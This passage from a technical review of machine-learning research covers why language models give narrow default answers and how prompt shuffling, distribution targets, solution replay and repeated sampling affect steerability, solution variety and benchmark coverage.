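Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models can't follow the other side or won't. They described one of the values and asked which of the two actions expressed it. When a model didn't follow an instruction to act on that value, the failure counts as "won't" if the model had identified the right action and "can't" if it hadn't. Most failures were "can't", since the models' ability to recognize the right action declined along with their steerability.

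The models may still have had the knowledge. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both values to the right actions. Independent random guesses would do this about a quarter of the time, but the final Llama-3.1 checkpoints scored near zero, which suggests that they picked the trained action whatever the question asked. A strong habit of choosing that action would produce the same result as a loss of understanding, but the models could still argue for the other side in their own words, which suggests that habit was the cause.

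Dierking and colleagues' repair of the final Llama-3.1 checkpoints also fits this explanation. They gave the models a short round of SFT on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default mostly stayed in place. They caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may only have learned to use the description of a value again. Still, such brief training could hardly have taught the models an unfamiliar set of values. The ability was probably still there, but the usual prompts no longer brought it out.

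Developers of deployed models rarely train them towards one side of a single question thousands of times. They combine many goals and often train models explicitly to follow instructions, which could protect steerability. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided training can damage steerability, but it does not show how much of this damage exists in commercial models.

### Setting a target for the default

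Recognition training restores steerability but leaves the default narrow. For questions on which a developer wants several views to appear, Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty. The developer chooses a target share for each view, and training maximises:

(average reward) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref) − γ × KL(shares of views ‖ target shares)

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, and γ sets the weight of the new penalty. Dierking and colleagues proved that the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them. At the optimum, the share of each view is proportional to:

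(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, where a = γ/(β + γ)

In the earlier example, a 60% preference and β = 0.1 lead to one answer in 98% of runs. If the two answers express different views and the target is 50% each, γ = 0.1 lowers the dominant view's share to 88%, and γ = 0.9 lowers it to 60%.

Calculating the shares separately for every prompt would take many samples, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools answers across prompts. One language model picks out the prompts that concern a given value, another rates each answer's stance on that value, and training compares the pooled ratings with the target. In two preliminary tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this method moved the spread of views on one value closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another value.

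Pooling limits what the method can do for repeated sampling. A model can meet a target of 50% by always taking one side on half the prompts and the other side on the rest. Users as a group would then see both views, but someone who ran a single prompt a thousand times might see only one.

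## Experiments on problems whose correct answers are all known

When a puzzle has exactly six solutions, researchers can see which ones a model never gives and test whether it can still produce them. They can't do this with stories, because nobody can list all the plots a model left out. A missing solution may be lost, meaning the model can no longer produce it under any reasonable prompt, or merely not preferred, meaning the model gives it readily when the prompt calls for it. More samples won't recover a lost solution. If the solution is only not preferred, a different prompt may find it much faster than more runs of the old one.

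### Testing for lost solutions

Hou and Tang tested six open-weight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-120b, on two kinds of puzzle. The 72 symbolic puzzles involved matching five items to five values, one each, with exclusions such as "E1 is not in V2" that left two, four or six solutions. The other 48 were logic grids about who lives in which house. Hou and Tang removed clues from these until two, three or four solutions fitted. The prompts said that any valid solution was acceptable, and each model answered each puzzle 32 times.

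They then gave the model a cue for each solution in turn. In one symbolic puzzle, E1 can take V1 or V3, and each choice leads to a different solution. Adding the fact "E1 is in V3" rules out one solution, but the model still has to work out the other four values.

The models could still produce the rare solutions when cued. For the three models that Hou and Tang studied most closely, cueing raised the share of runs that produced the rarest solutions in the six-solution puzzles from 4–10% to 95–100%. Two other models succeeded in all 2,304 of their cued runs on the symbolic puzzles.

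But the cues also made the puzzles easier. In the six-solution puzzles, half of the solutions needed two or more added facts, which left at most three values to work out.

In a second test, Hou and Tang asked four of the models for a solution and then, without adding any facts, for "a different solution" in the same conversation. On average, two answers can cover at most 61% of the solutions to a symbolic puzzle in their set, and the models' first two answers covered 56 to 61%. The second answer was therefore nearly always new and correct.

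Plain resampling also found many of the alternatives. In 32 runs on the six-solution puzzles, the three main models found 67 to 78% of the solutions, as one would expect if the rarer solutions each had a probability of a few per cent.

### The same default in different models

If a model chose at random, the most frequent solution in 32 answers would make up about 57% of them on average in a puzzle with two solutions and 26% in a puzzle with six. The models' defaults exceeded the random-choice share by 21 to 42 percentage points in puzzles with two or four solutions, and by 28 to 47 points in puzzles with six.

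Different models also tended to have the same default. Any two of the six agreed on 63 to 91% of the symbolic puzzles and 66 to 95% of the logic grids. If one of the two had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 30% of the symbolic puzzles and 39% of the logic grids.

Asking a second model may therefore add less variety than one might hope. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the gain for seven commercial and open models on a different set of tasks. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they compared four answers from each model with eight answers from one. Mixing always found more distinct solutions than the average of the two models used alone, but only 0.1 to 0.3 more per problem. It beat both models in fewer than half of the pairs.

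One might suspect that these defaults are just the solutions any sensible solver would choose. People's choices suggest otherwise. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions to 104 people, and 100 times each to three models. They measured variety among correct answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all solutions:

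| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Find a shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Place rooks that don't attack each other | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Find a certain mine or safe cell in Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Place one digit legally in a Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

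People gave the most varied answers on every kind of puzzle, and the models' choices were more similar to each other than to people's. Telling a model to answer as a human participant would, or giving it more reasoning effort, did not reliably make its choices more varied.

Each person saw each puzzle only once, though, so the human figures describe a group rather than an individual. One person who saw the same Sudoku a hundred times, with no memory of it, might pick the same cell every time. The comparison is most useful for judging what happens when many people ask one model a question instead of answering it themselves.

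### Predicting the default

Hou and Tang proposed that models behave as if they worked through a puzzle in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution. They compared two such orders, one that fills in the items alphabetically and one that starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, which is a standard method in programs that solve such puzzles.

One of their symbolic puzzles, relabeled here for simplicity, shows the difference. Items A to E must go into slots 1 to 5. A, B and D have two possible slots each, and C and E have three. Both orders start with A in slot 1 and B in slot 3. This leaves slots 2, 4 and 5, and E can't go in slot 5.

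- **Alphabetical order** comes to C next and puts it in slot 2, the first that is free. It then tries D in slot 4, but this would leave slot 5 for E. So D goes in slot 5 and E in slot 4.
- **Most constrained first** comes to D next, because D has fewer options than C, and puts it in slot 4. It then tries C in slot 2, but this would again leave slot 5 for E. So C goes in slot 5 and E in slot 2.

| Order | A | B | C | D | E |
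|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Most constrained first | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Hou and Tang wrote down both predictions for 48 new puzzles, each in four versions, before any model answered them. Where the predictions differed, all six models matched the second order more often, by 26 to 45 percentage points. The second order correctly predicted the most frequent answer in 63 to 69% of all versions, while a random guess would be right in about 21%.

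That leaves about a third of the defaults unexplained. A mixture of eight search orders, fitted to each model's answers, accounted for only 52 to 80% of the choices, and the rest looked random. It is also unclear what makes an item come first. In the original puzzles, the most constrained item is also the one the exclusions mention most often. When Hou and Tang repeated facts about other items to break this link, the four models they tested still followed the number of options. When they replaced an item's exclusions with one short fact ("E4 is V1 or V5"), only the two gpt-oss models still did. Hou and Tang treat the rule as a description of the answers and do not claim that models run such a search internally.

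The order in which the prompt lists things has a large effect on some tasks. When Hou and Tang reversed the lists of values in the logic grids, the share of answers matching the solution predicted for the new order rose by 30 to 52 percentage points in all six models. But the models' choices barely changed when Wang and colleagues reversed the order of the numbers in their arithmetic puzzles.

### Shuffling the prompt and asking for a random choice

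If the order determines the default, changing the order from run to run should vary the answers. Hou and Tang tested this in two ways. In the first, they gave the values random labels and listed the facts in a random order, then translated the answers back. In the second, they left the puzzle unchanged and told the model to search in an order they had drawn at random. They compared both methods with asking the model to choose a valid solution uniformly at random.

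Their measure, breadth, is the effective number of solutions as a percentage of all solutions. The table gives the range across models, in percentage points:

| Change to the prompt | Symbolic puzzles | Logic grids |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled presentation | +28 to +43 | +13 to +31 |
| Random search order | +26 to +49 | +11 to +44 |
| Request for a random choice | −3 to +2 | +1 to +5 |

On the six-solution puzzles, for example, shuffling raised Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions from about 2.5 to 4.6, while the share of valid answers fell only from 98% to 97%. Across both tasks, breadth increased without an unacceptable loss of validity in 21 of 22 tests of the two order changes. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B on shuffled logic grids, where validity fell by 4 points.

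Raising the temperature was a poor substitute for shuffling. An increase of 0.25 added only 2 to 7 points of breadth on the symbolic puzzles, and with an increase of 0.5, two of the three models produced almost no valid answers. On the symbolic puzzles, shuffling also beat Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.

The direct request failed, which fits the earlier experiments with random numbers, in which models were poor at producing randomness but could use randomness supplied to them. Shuffling supplies that randomness, but it also means that the runs no longer share a prompt. Each shuffled version of the prompt has its own output distribution with its own default, and the extra variety comes largely from moving between versions.

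Calendars were an exception. Hou and Tang gave the models the busy times of several people and asked for a meeting slot, with two to six slots available. Five of the six models favoured the earliest one. Shuffling the people, their appointments and the days barely changed breadth in five models and slightly reduced it in the sixth. This is probably because the earliest slot is still the earliest however the prompt lists the appointments, but Hou and Tang didn't test this explanation.

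Telling the models to try the possible times in a random order helped by 14 to 53 points, but in four of the six models it also produced too many invalid answers to pass the test. The cues were also less reliable on calendars. Three models gave cued alternatives about 7 to 9 points less often than their cued default, so a cue doesn't always recover an unpreferred answer as reliably as the preferred one.

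### What RLVR does to the alternatives

Hou and Tang couldn't test base models on their puzzles, so their results don't show when the alternatives became rare. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured this for RLVR with ModeBench, a benchmark of five tasks:

- colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours
- combining given numbers to reach a target
- writing a short Python function that returns a factor of each of four numbers
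- choosing a sequence of algebraic steps that solves an equation
- choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits

The main measure is the one described earlier, the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three RLVR methods: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes. On new problems, the model's correct answers were less varied after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The largest change was on the Python task, where the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

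As in the Olmo 3 comparison, the averages before and after training can cover different problems. Still, the average falls in nearly every combination, as one would expect from the winner-takes-all dynamics of on-policy training.

#### Replaying each distinct solution

The proposed remedy stores correct solutions so that training doesn't depend on the model finding the rarer ones again. The first time a new correct solution to a training problem appears, the method saves one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Training then continues as usual, but also makes each stored example more probable. Every stored solution gets equal weight, no matter how often the model found it.

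d'Aliberti and colleagues added this to Dr. GRPO and MaxRL for three models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the average gains over the same method without replay, in percentage points:

| Method with replay added | Problems solved within eight attempts | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +28 to +44 | +13 to +29 |
| MaxRL | +13 to +31 | +5 to +30 |

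In graph colouring, replaying solutions with equal weight gave the smallest model about 0.6 more distinct solutions per problem than replaying them in proportion to how often they had appeared.

The extra solutions could be useful when circumstances changed. In one test, d'Aliberti and colleagues withdrew an option, such as one of the colours, after the model had answered, then checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one did by about 20 percentage points in graph colouring, but by almost nothing in algebra.

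Replay can only preserve solutions that the model finds during training. After training on the algebra task with MaxRL, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved no problems. With replay, it solved 74% within eight attempts, but nearly always in the same way.

Replay isn't always the best method either. On the snack task, two correct answers had a 93% chance of differing with a strong KL penalty, compared with 56% with replay, at similar accuracy. The starting model's answers were already very varied on that task, so staying close to it was enough to keep them varied.

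### 512 runs of one prompt

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested how far brute repetition gets with a strong model. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 32 problems per task at each of three difficulty levels, and drew 512 answers to every problem. The table gives the ranges across levels for four of the five tasks:

| Task | Known solutions per problem | Found in 512 runs | Added by the last 256 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
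| Graph colouring | about 6 at the easiest level | 1.7 to 2.6 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Algebraic steps | 5 or more | 1.0 to 1.9 | about 0 at the two harder levels |
| Python factors | 222 to 355 | 1.3 to 3.8 | at most 0.07 at the two harder levels |
| Snack ingredients | 16 to 17 | 4.9 to 6.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

In the first three tasks, the curves were nearly flat well below the known number of solutions. The model could still solve the tasks. In a separate run of eight answers per problem on the hardest graphs, all 1,024 answers were correct, but two correct colourings of the same graph matched 95% of the time. With an even spread, they would have matched about 19% of the time.

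The Python row is probably the least worrying, although it looks the most dramatic. A solution there is a list of factors, one for each of the four numbers. For 18, 82, 91 and 93, an obvious program returns the smallest factors, 2, 2, 7 and 3. Another 31 lists are valid, including 9, 41, 7 and 31, but most of them are lists that few people would want a program to return. The missing colourings are better evidence of a narrow default, because one valid colouring is usually as natural as another.

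#### When a new wording finds more

Even together, these results and Hou and Tang's don't quite show that a cue would immediately bring out the solutions that 512 runs miss. Hou and Tang did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models they did test found most solutions within 32 runs. On their graph-colouring problems, five of the six models produced cued alternatives about as reliably as their default. D'Aliberti and colleagues also used graph colouring, but with different graphs, and they did not cue GPT-5.6 Sol.

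For 16 problems at each of the two harder levels, d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the original algebra prompt's guidance on how to order the steps, and drew 64 answers with each wording. Among eight correct answers, the neutral wording gave about 0.87 more distinct solutions than the original at one level and 0.86 more at the other. With the original wording, 512 runs had found only about one solution in total, so a few answers to the neutral prompt included solutions that hundreds of runs of the original had missed.

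This is direct evidence that resampling can stall where a changed prompt succeeds, though it comes from one model and one task. The two tests covered different numbers of problems, and the comparison of wordings included only problems with at least eight correct answers under both wordings. The prompt also caused part of the narrow default by steering the model towards one order of steps.

Wang and colleagues found something similar with pictures of puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose the same cell of a given Sudoku. When they mirrored Sudoku and Minesweeper boards and mapped the answers back, the set of solutions stayed the same, but the models' choices shifted strongly, while people's hardly changed.

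Changing a prompt's wording doesn't always produce more varied solutions. Small Qwen2.5 models that d'Aliberti and colleagues had trained with RLVR gave only one algebraic solution per problem under either wording. The models may have lost the ability to produce other solutions, or they may have needed stronger prompting. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody cued the models toward the other solutions.

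Cueing is also limited in practice because a researcher must already know a solution to write a cue for it. This is easy for a small puzzle when a program can list all six solutions, but impossible for an undiscovered proof or an original plot. Shuffling and rewording don't require knowing the solutions, so they are more useful for finding answers, while cueing is mainly a way to diagnose why answers are missing. Hou and Tang leave open whether shuffling works as well when there are thousands of possible answers.

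### Facts that a model recognises but never states

Factual questions allow a similar test, because the correct answer is known even when the model never gives it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on obscure facts, such as who makes a certain vehicle or who wrote a certain book. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong.

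To test whether the models still encoded the right answer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. They then added the right answer to the sampled ones and had the probe rank them all. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

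Some of these successes could be luck. For one question, about the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, 1,000 runs produced only five different answers. If a list contains five wrong answers and the right one, a random ranking puts the right one first a sixth of the time. But the probe ranked answers better than the models' own probabilities did for all three models and all four types of fact, which luck can't easily explain.

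Repeated sampling is limited by the correct answers missing from the samples. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. The same probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. A better verifier can't close this gap, because it can only choose from the answers the model generates.

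These facts don't fit neatly into either category. They aren't entirely lost, because the models hold information that separates the right answer from the wrong ones. But a probe only ranks answers it is given, whereas a cued model in the puzzle experiments had to write the solution itself.

Later work suggests that models can recall some of these facts if they reason before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning consistently raises pass@k, even for large k, although the questions need no chain of deductions. Writing down related facts seems to help the model retrieve the one it needs, but inventing false ones makes the final answer less accurate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 15% of facts that they had not stored. A thousand direct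 answers can therefore miss a fact that the same model would often recall if it reasoned first.

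## Experiments with hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem

In the puzzle experiments, hundreds of runs often repeated solutions the model had already found. Most benchmarks don't penalise this repetition because they require only one correct answer per problem, so drawing many samples can look very productive on them.

### Up to 10,000 attempts

*Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues, popularized the view of repeated sampling as a search. The study used five benchmarks. GSM8K and the harder MATH contain mathematics problems with short final answers. The other three come with automatic checks. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, CodeContests requires solutions to programming competition problems that pass test cases, and SWE-bench Lite requires repairs to real software that pass the project's own tests.

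Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. The software repairs involved more text than these models could handle, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each of those. Smaller models also tried MATH and CodeContests. Some of the largest gains were:

| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
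| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%. Repeated attempts could also cost less than a single attempt with another model. Five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% of the benchmark for $10.80, while one GPT-4o attempt per problem solved 24.0% for $39.

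These scores are now out of date, but Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the released samples and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts on MATH. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, coverage after ten attempts would be 96%, but it was only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B did poorly on mostly the same problems, so mixing the two models' attempts added only 1.6 percentage points to coverage.

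As described earlier, voting and reward models gained almost nothing on MATH from samples beyond the first hundred. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a general reason: more samples make a good answer more likely to appear, but they provide no information about which answer is good.

Better selection may still be possible. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on GSM8K and found it sound in 96 cases. Even on problems the model rarely solved, most correct answers had valid reasoning, which a good judge could recognise.

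### Guessing from a list

Short answers can also be right by luck. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of luck alone with a baseline that does not use the question. Its k attempts are the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set.

They compared this list with up to 1,000 model samples on the same 128 MATH problems and on 128 factual questions from EntityQuestions. On MATH, every Pythia model did worse than the list. With 1,000 guesses, the list covered 73% of the problems, more than Pythia-160M covered in 10,000 attempts.

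Yona and colleagues also tried a mixed strategy that takes a few samples from the model and then continues with the list. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the results were:

| How the 1,000 attempts were made | Coverage |
|---|---|
| List only | 73% |
| 10 model samples, then 990 guesses from the list | 91% |
| Model samples only | 97% |

The last 990 model samples thus added only 6 points more than guessing would have. They were still better than guesses, since they reduced the unsolved share from 9% to 3%. On EntityQuestions, the list overtook the models once there were enough attempts, and the mixed strategy beat both.

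The list never repeats an answer, while independent samples often do. A model that loses to the list may therefore be repeating answers, lacking knowledge, or both.

Yona and colleagues read ten correct MATH answers from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine. The earlier check used a stronger model on easier problems, so the two results are compatible. Neither check included the rare correct answers that Llama models gave to hard MATH problems, although the top of the coverage curve depends on them.

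The objection applies to tasks with short, guessable answers. Nobody can solve a programming problem or prove a theorem by trying common programs or proofs. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, but the result is also consistent with the models' success on MATH being mostly luck.

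Even a rare answer can be guessable, though. Yona and colleagues give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, the giraffe, is rare in the training set, but anyone who lists enough mammals will eventually name it.

### When wrong answers pass the test

A program is unlikely to pass software tests by luck, but it can pass them and still have bugs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which passing programs were correct.

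Iyengar gives a formula for the effect of such errors on a single problem. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system returns a randomly chosen passing answer, the chance that it returns a correct one after N attempts is:

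(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The fraction tp/s is the share of passing answers that are correct. As explained earlier, more attempts can't raise it, so it is a ceiling on success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right in 1% of attempts and that the tests accept every correct program and 0.5% of the wrong ones:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | System returns a correct program | System returns a wrong program |
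|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 52% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 67% | 33% |

Because of this ceiling, some of the weaker models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match a single GPT-4o attempt with any number of samples.

More attempts can do harm if a program with a hidden bug is worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that passed the original tests. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this test, even though the score didn't count the compute used for the attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so later passes came mostly from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

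The best number of attempts depends heavily on the penalty and the model. For the Code Llama models, errors increased only gradually, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Without a penalty, extra attempts never lowered the score.

Later evidence confirms that the verifier's error rate depends on the model it checks. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A stronger model's passing programs can still be more reliable, because fewer of its programs are wrong to begin with. If Vicuna were right in 10% of attempts and GPT-4o in 87%, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's.

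Using several language models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, another selection of MATH problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and using nine judgements raised the success rate by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

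Verifiers also reject correct answers. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, Brown and colleagues found that the tests rejected at least one program that the benchmark lists as correct. This is usually less serious than accepting a wrong answer, because a later attempt may pass. Proof checkers such as Lean accept only valid proofs, so Stroebl and colleagues exempt them from their conclusion.

False passes can also get into training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that with large sampling budgets, more answers to very hard problems pass the verifier, and passing answers to these problems are the most likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues warn of a similar risk with lucky guesses, since a model rewarded for the final answer also learns from the faulty reasoning that led to it.

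### What newer models gain

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, the latest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total number of tokens. The average share of problems solved was:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
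|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The gain tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though this test included only 12 problems.

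That doesn't mean that repetition has stopped working, because each short attempt had only a tenth of the tokens. Ten full-length attempts would solve at least as many problems as one of them. A long attempt also included some repetition already, since it could submit many answers and counted as a success if any was right. The medical figures need care too, because a conversation counted as "solved" if it scored above the median, even if the answer wasn't perfect.

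In half of the runs, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. Yet 86% of the failed FrontierMath runs and 99% of the failed SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. A model can evidently get stuck on an answer even after learning that it is wrong.

Independent runs can also stop finding new solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems, whose answers are typically too complicated to guess. According to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), one run solved 29% of the problems and all 32 together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

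Adding runs from other models solved surprisingly few additional problems, unless those models had different tools. Across all the models and runs Epoch AI had collected, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the collection with web search, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs.

Epoch AI estimated that even rerunning all these models indefinitely would solve less than 70% of the set. Part of that limit came from errors in the benchmark, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). When the answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong on every run, so the models appear unable to solve the problem.

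Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version. This shows that a flat coverage curve doesn't reliably predict what later models will solve. Because both the model and the benchmark had changed, the new score can't show how much of the old limit came from errors in the benchmark.

### Success without a new approach

Coverage can rise with more attempts even if the model never changes its approach. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. One attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so 709 attempts have about an even chance of including a success. Every attempt could follow the same plan, and the successful one would differ only in having no mistakes.

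Coverage can therefore be high while variety is low, as on the hardest colouring puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time but nearly always gave the same solution. Researchers have to compare the solutions to find out whether the samples explored different approaches. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues relied only on the random choice of tokens for variety, and they suggest that varying the prompt or showing the model its earlier attempts might work better.

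Low coverage can also hide useful variety. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, one run solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report written with an AI tool, Naskręcki examined eleven independent attempts at a problem that required seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt reached the right answer, but together they covered most of the solution. Coverage counts the other ten as failures, and because the runs were independent, none could build on what another had found.

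## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning reaches new solutions

Comparing a model's coverage curves before and after RLVR can also show what the training does. Researchers call the effect sharpening if training only raises the frequency of correct answers that the model already gave occasionally. The trained model should then lead with few samples per problem, and the untrained one should catch up as the number of samples grows. They call the effect expansion if training makes new solutions reachable, in which case the trained model should keep its lead. The difference matters to anyone who has a reliable verifier and can draw many samples, because if training only sharpens the model, the untrained version could serve them just as well.

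### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with copies that other teams had trained with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. Each model received the same prompt, with no worked examples, up to 1,024 times per problem. They also tested programming and picture-based mathematics, where the starting models had already had some tuning.

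The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, one trained model started almost 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind.

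A base model's lead of this kind could come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The AIME sample is too small to settle much, but the programming results, where luck matters far less, showed the same pattern.

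Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR sharpens, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. As further evidence, they report that a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions low perplexity, meaning that it assigned their tokens high probability on average.

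The perplexity evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a single crucial step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose once in a million runs, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4% compared with a token of probability 1.

The crossing is also less universal than the headline result suggests. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six different algorithms, none of the six models was behind the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. On new problems from Omni-MATH, a harder set, they ended between 2.1 points below it and 0.6 above. Longer training with GRPO made the loss larger:

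| Omni-MATH, new problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by 15 points while coverage fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by only 3 more points and coverage fell by more than 4.

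Some of the loss could come from the decoding settings. All models were sampled with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which removes more alternatives from a model whose probabilities are already concentrated. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as spread out as the base model's, its coverage improved only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty during training left single-attempt accuracy about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, which fits the earlier point that such a penalty does little to protect variety.

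### Why the curves cross

Two strategies are enough to make the curves cross. Suppose strategy A always solves 90% of the problems and never the rest, while strategy B solves only the remaining 10%. Before training, the model picks each strategy half the time. Training shifts it to A in 99% of runs, because A earns more reward:

| Runs per problem | Coverage at 50/50 | Coverage at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
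| 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 3 | 88% | 90% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

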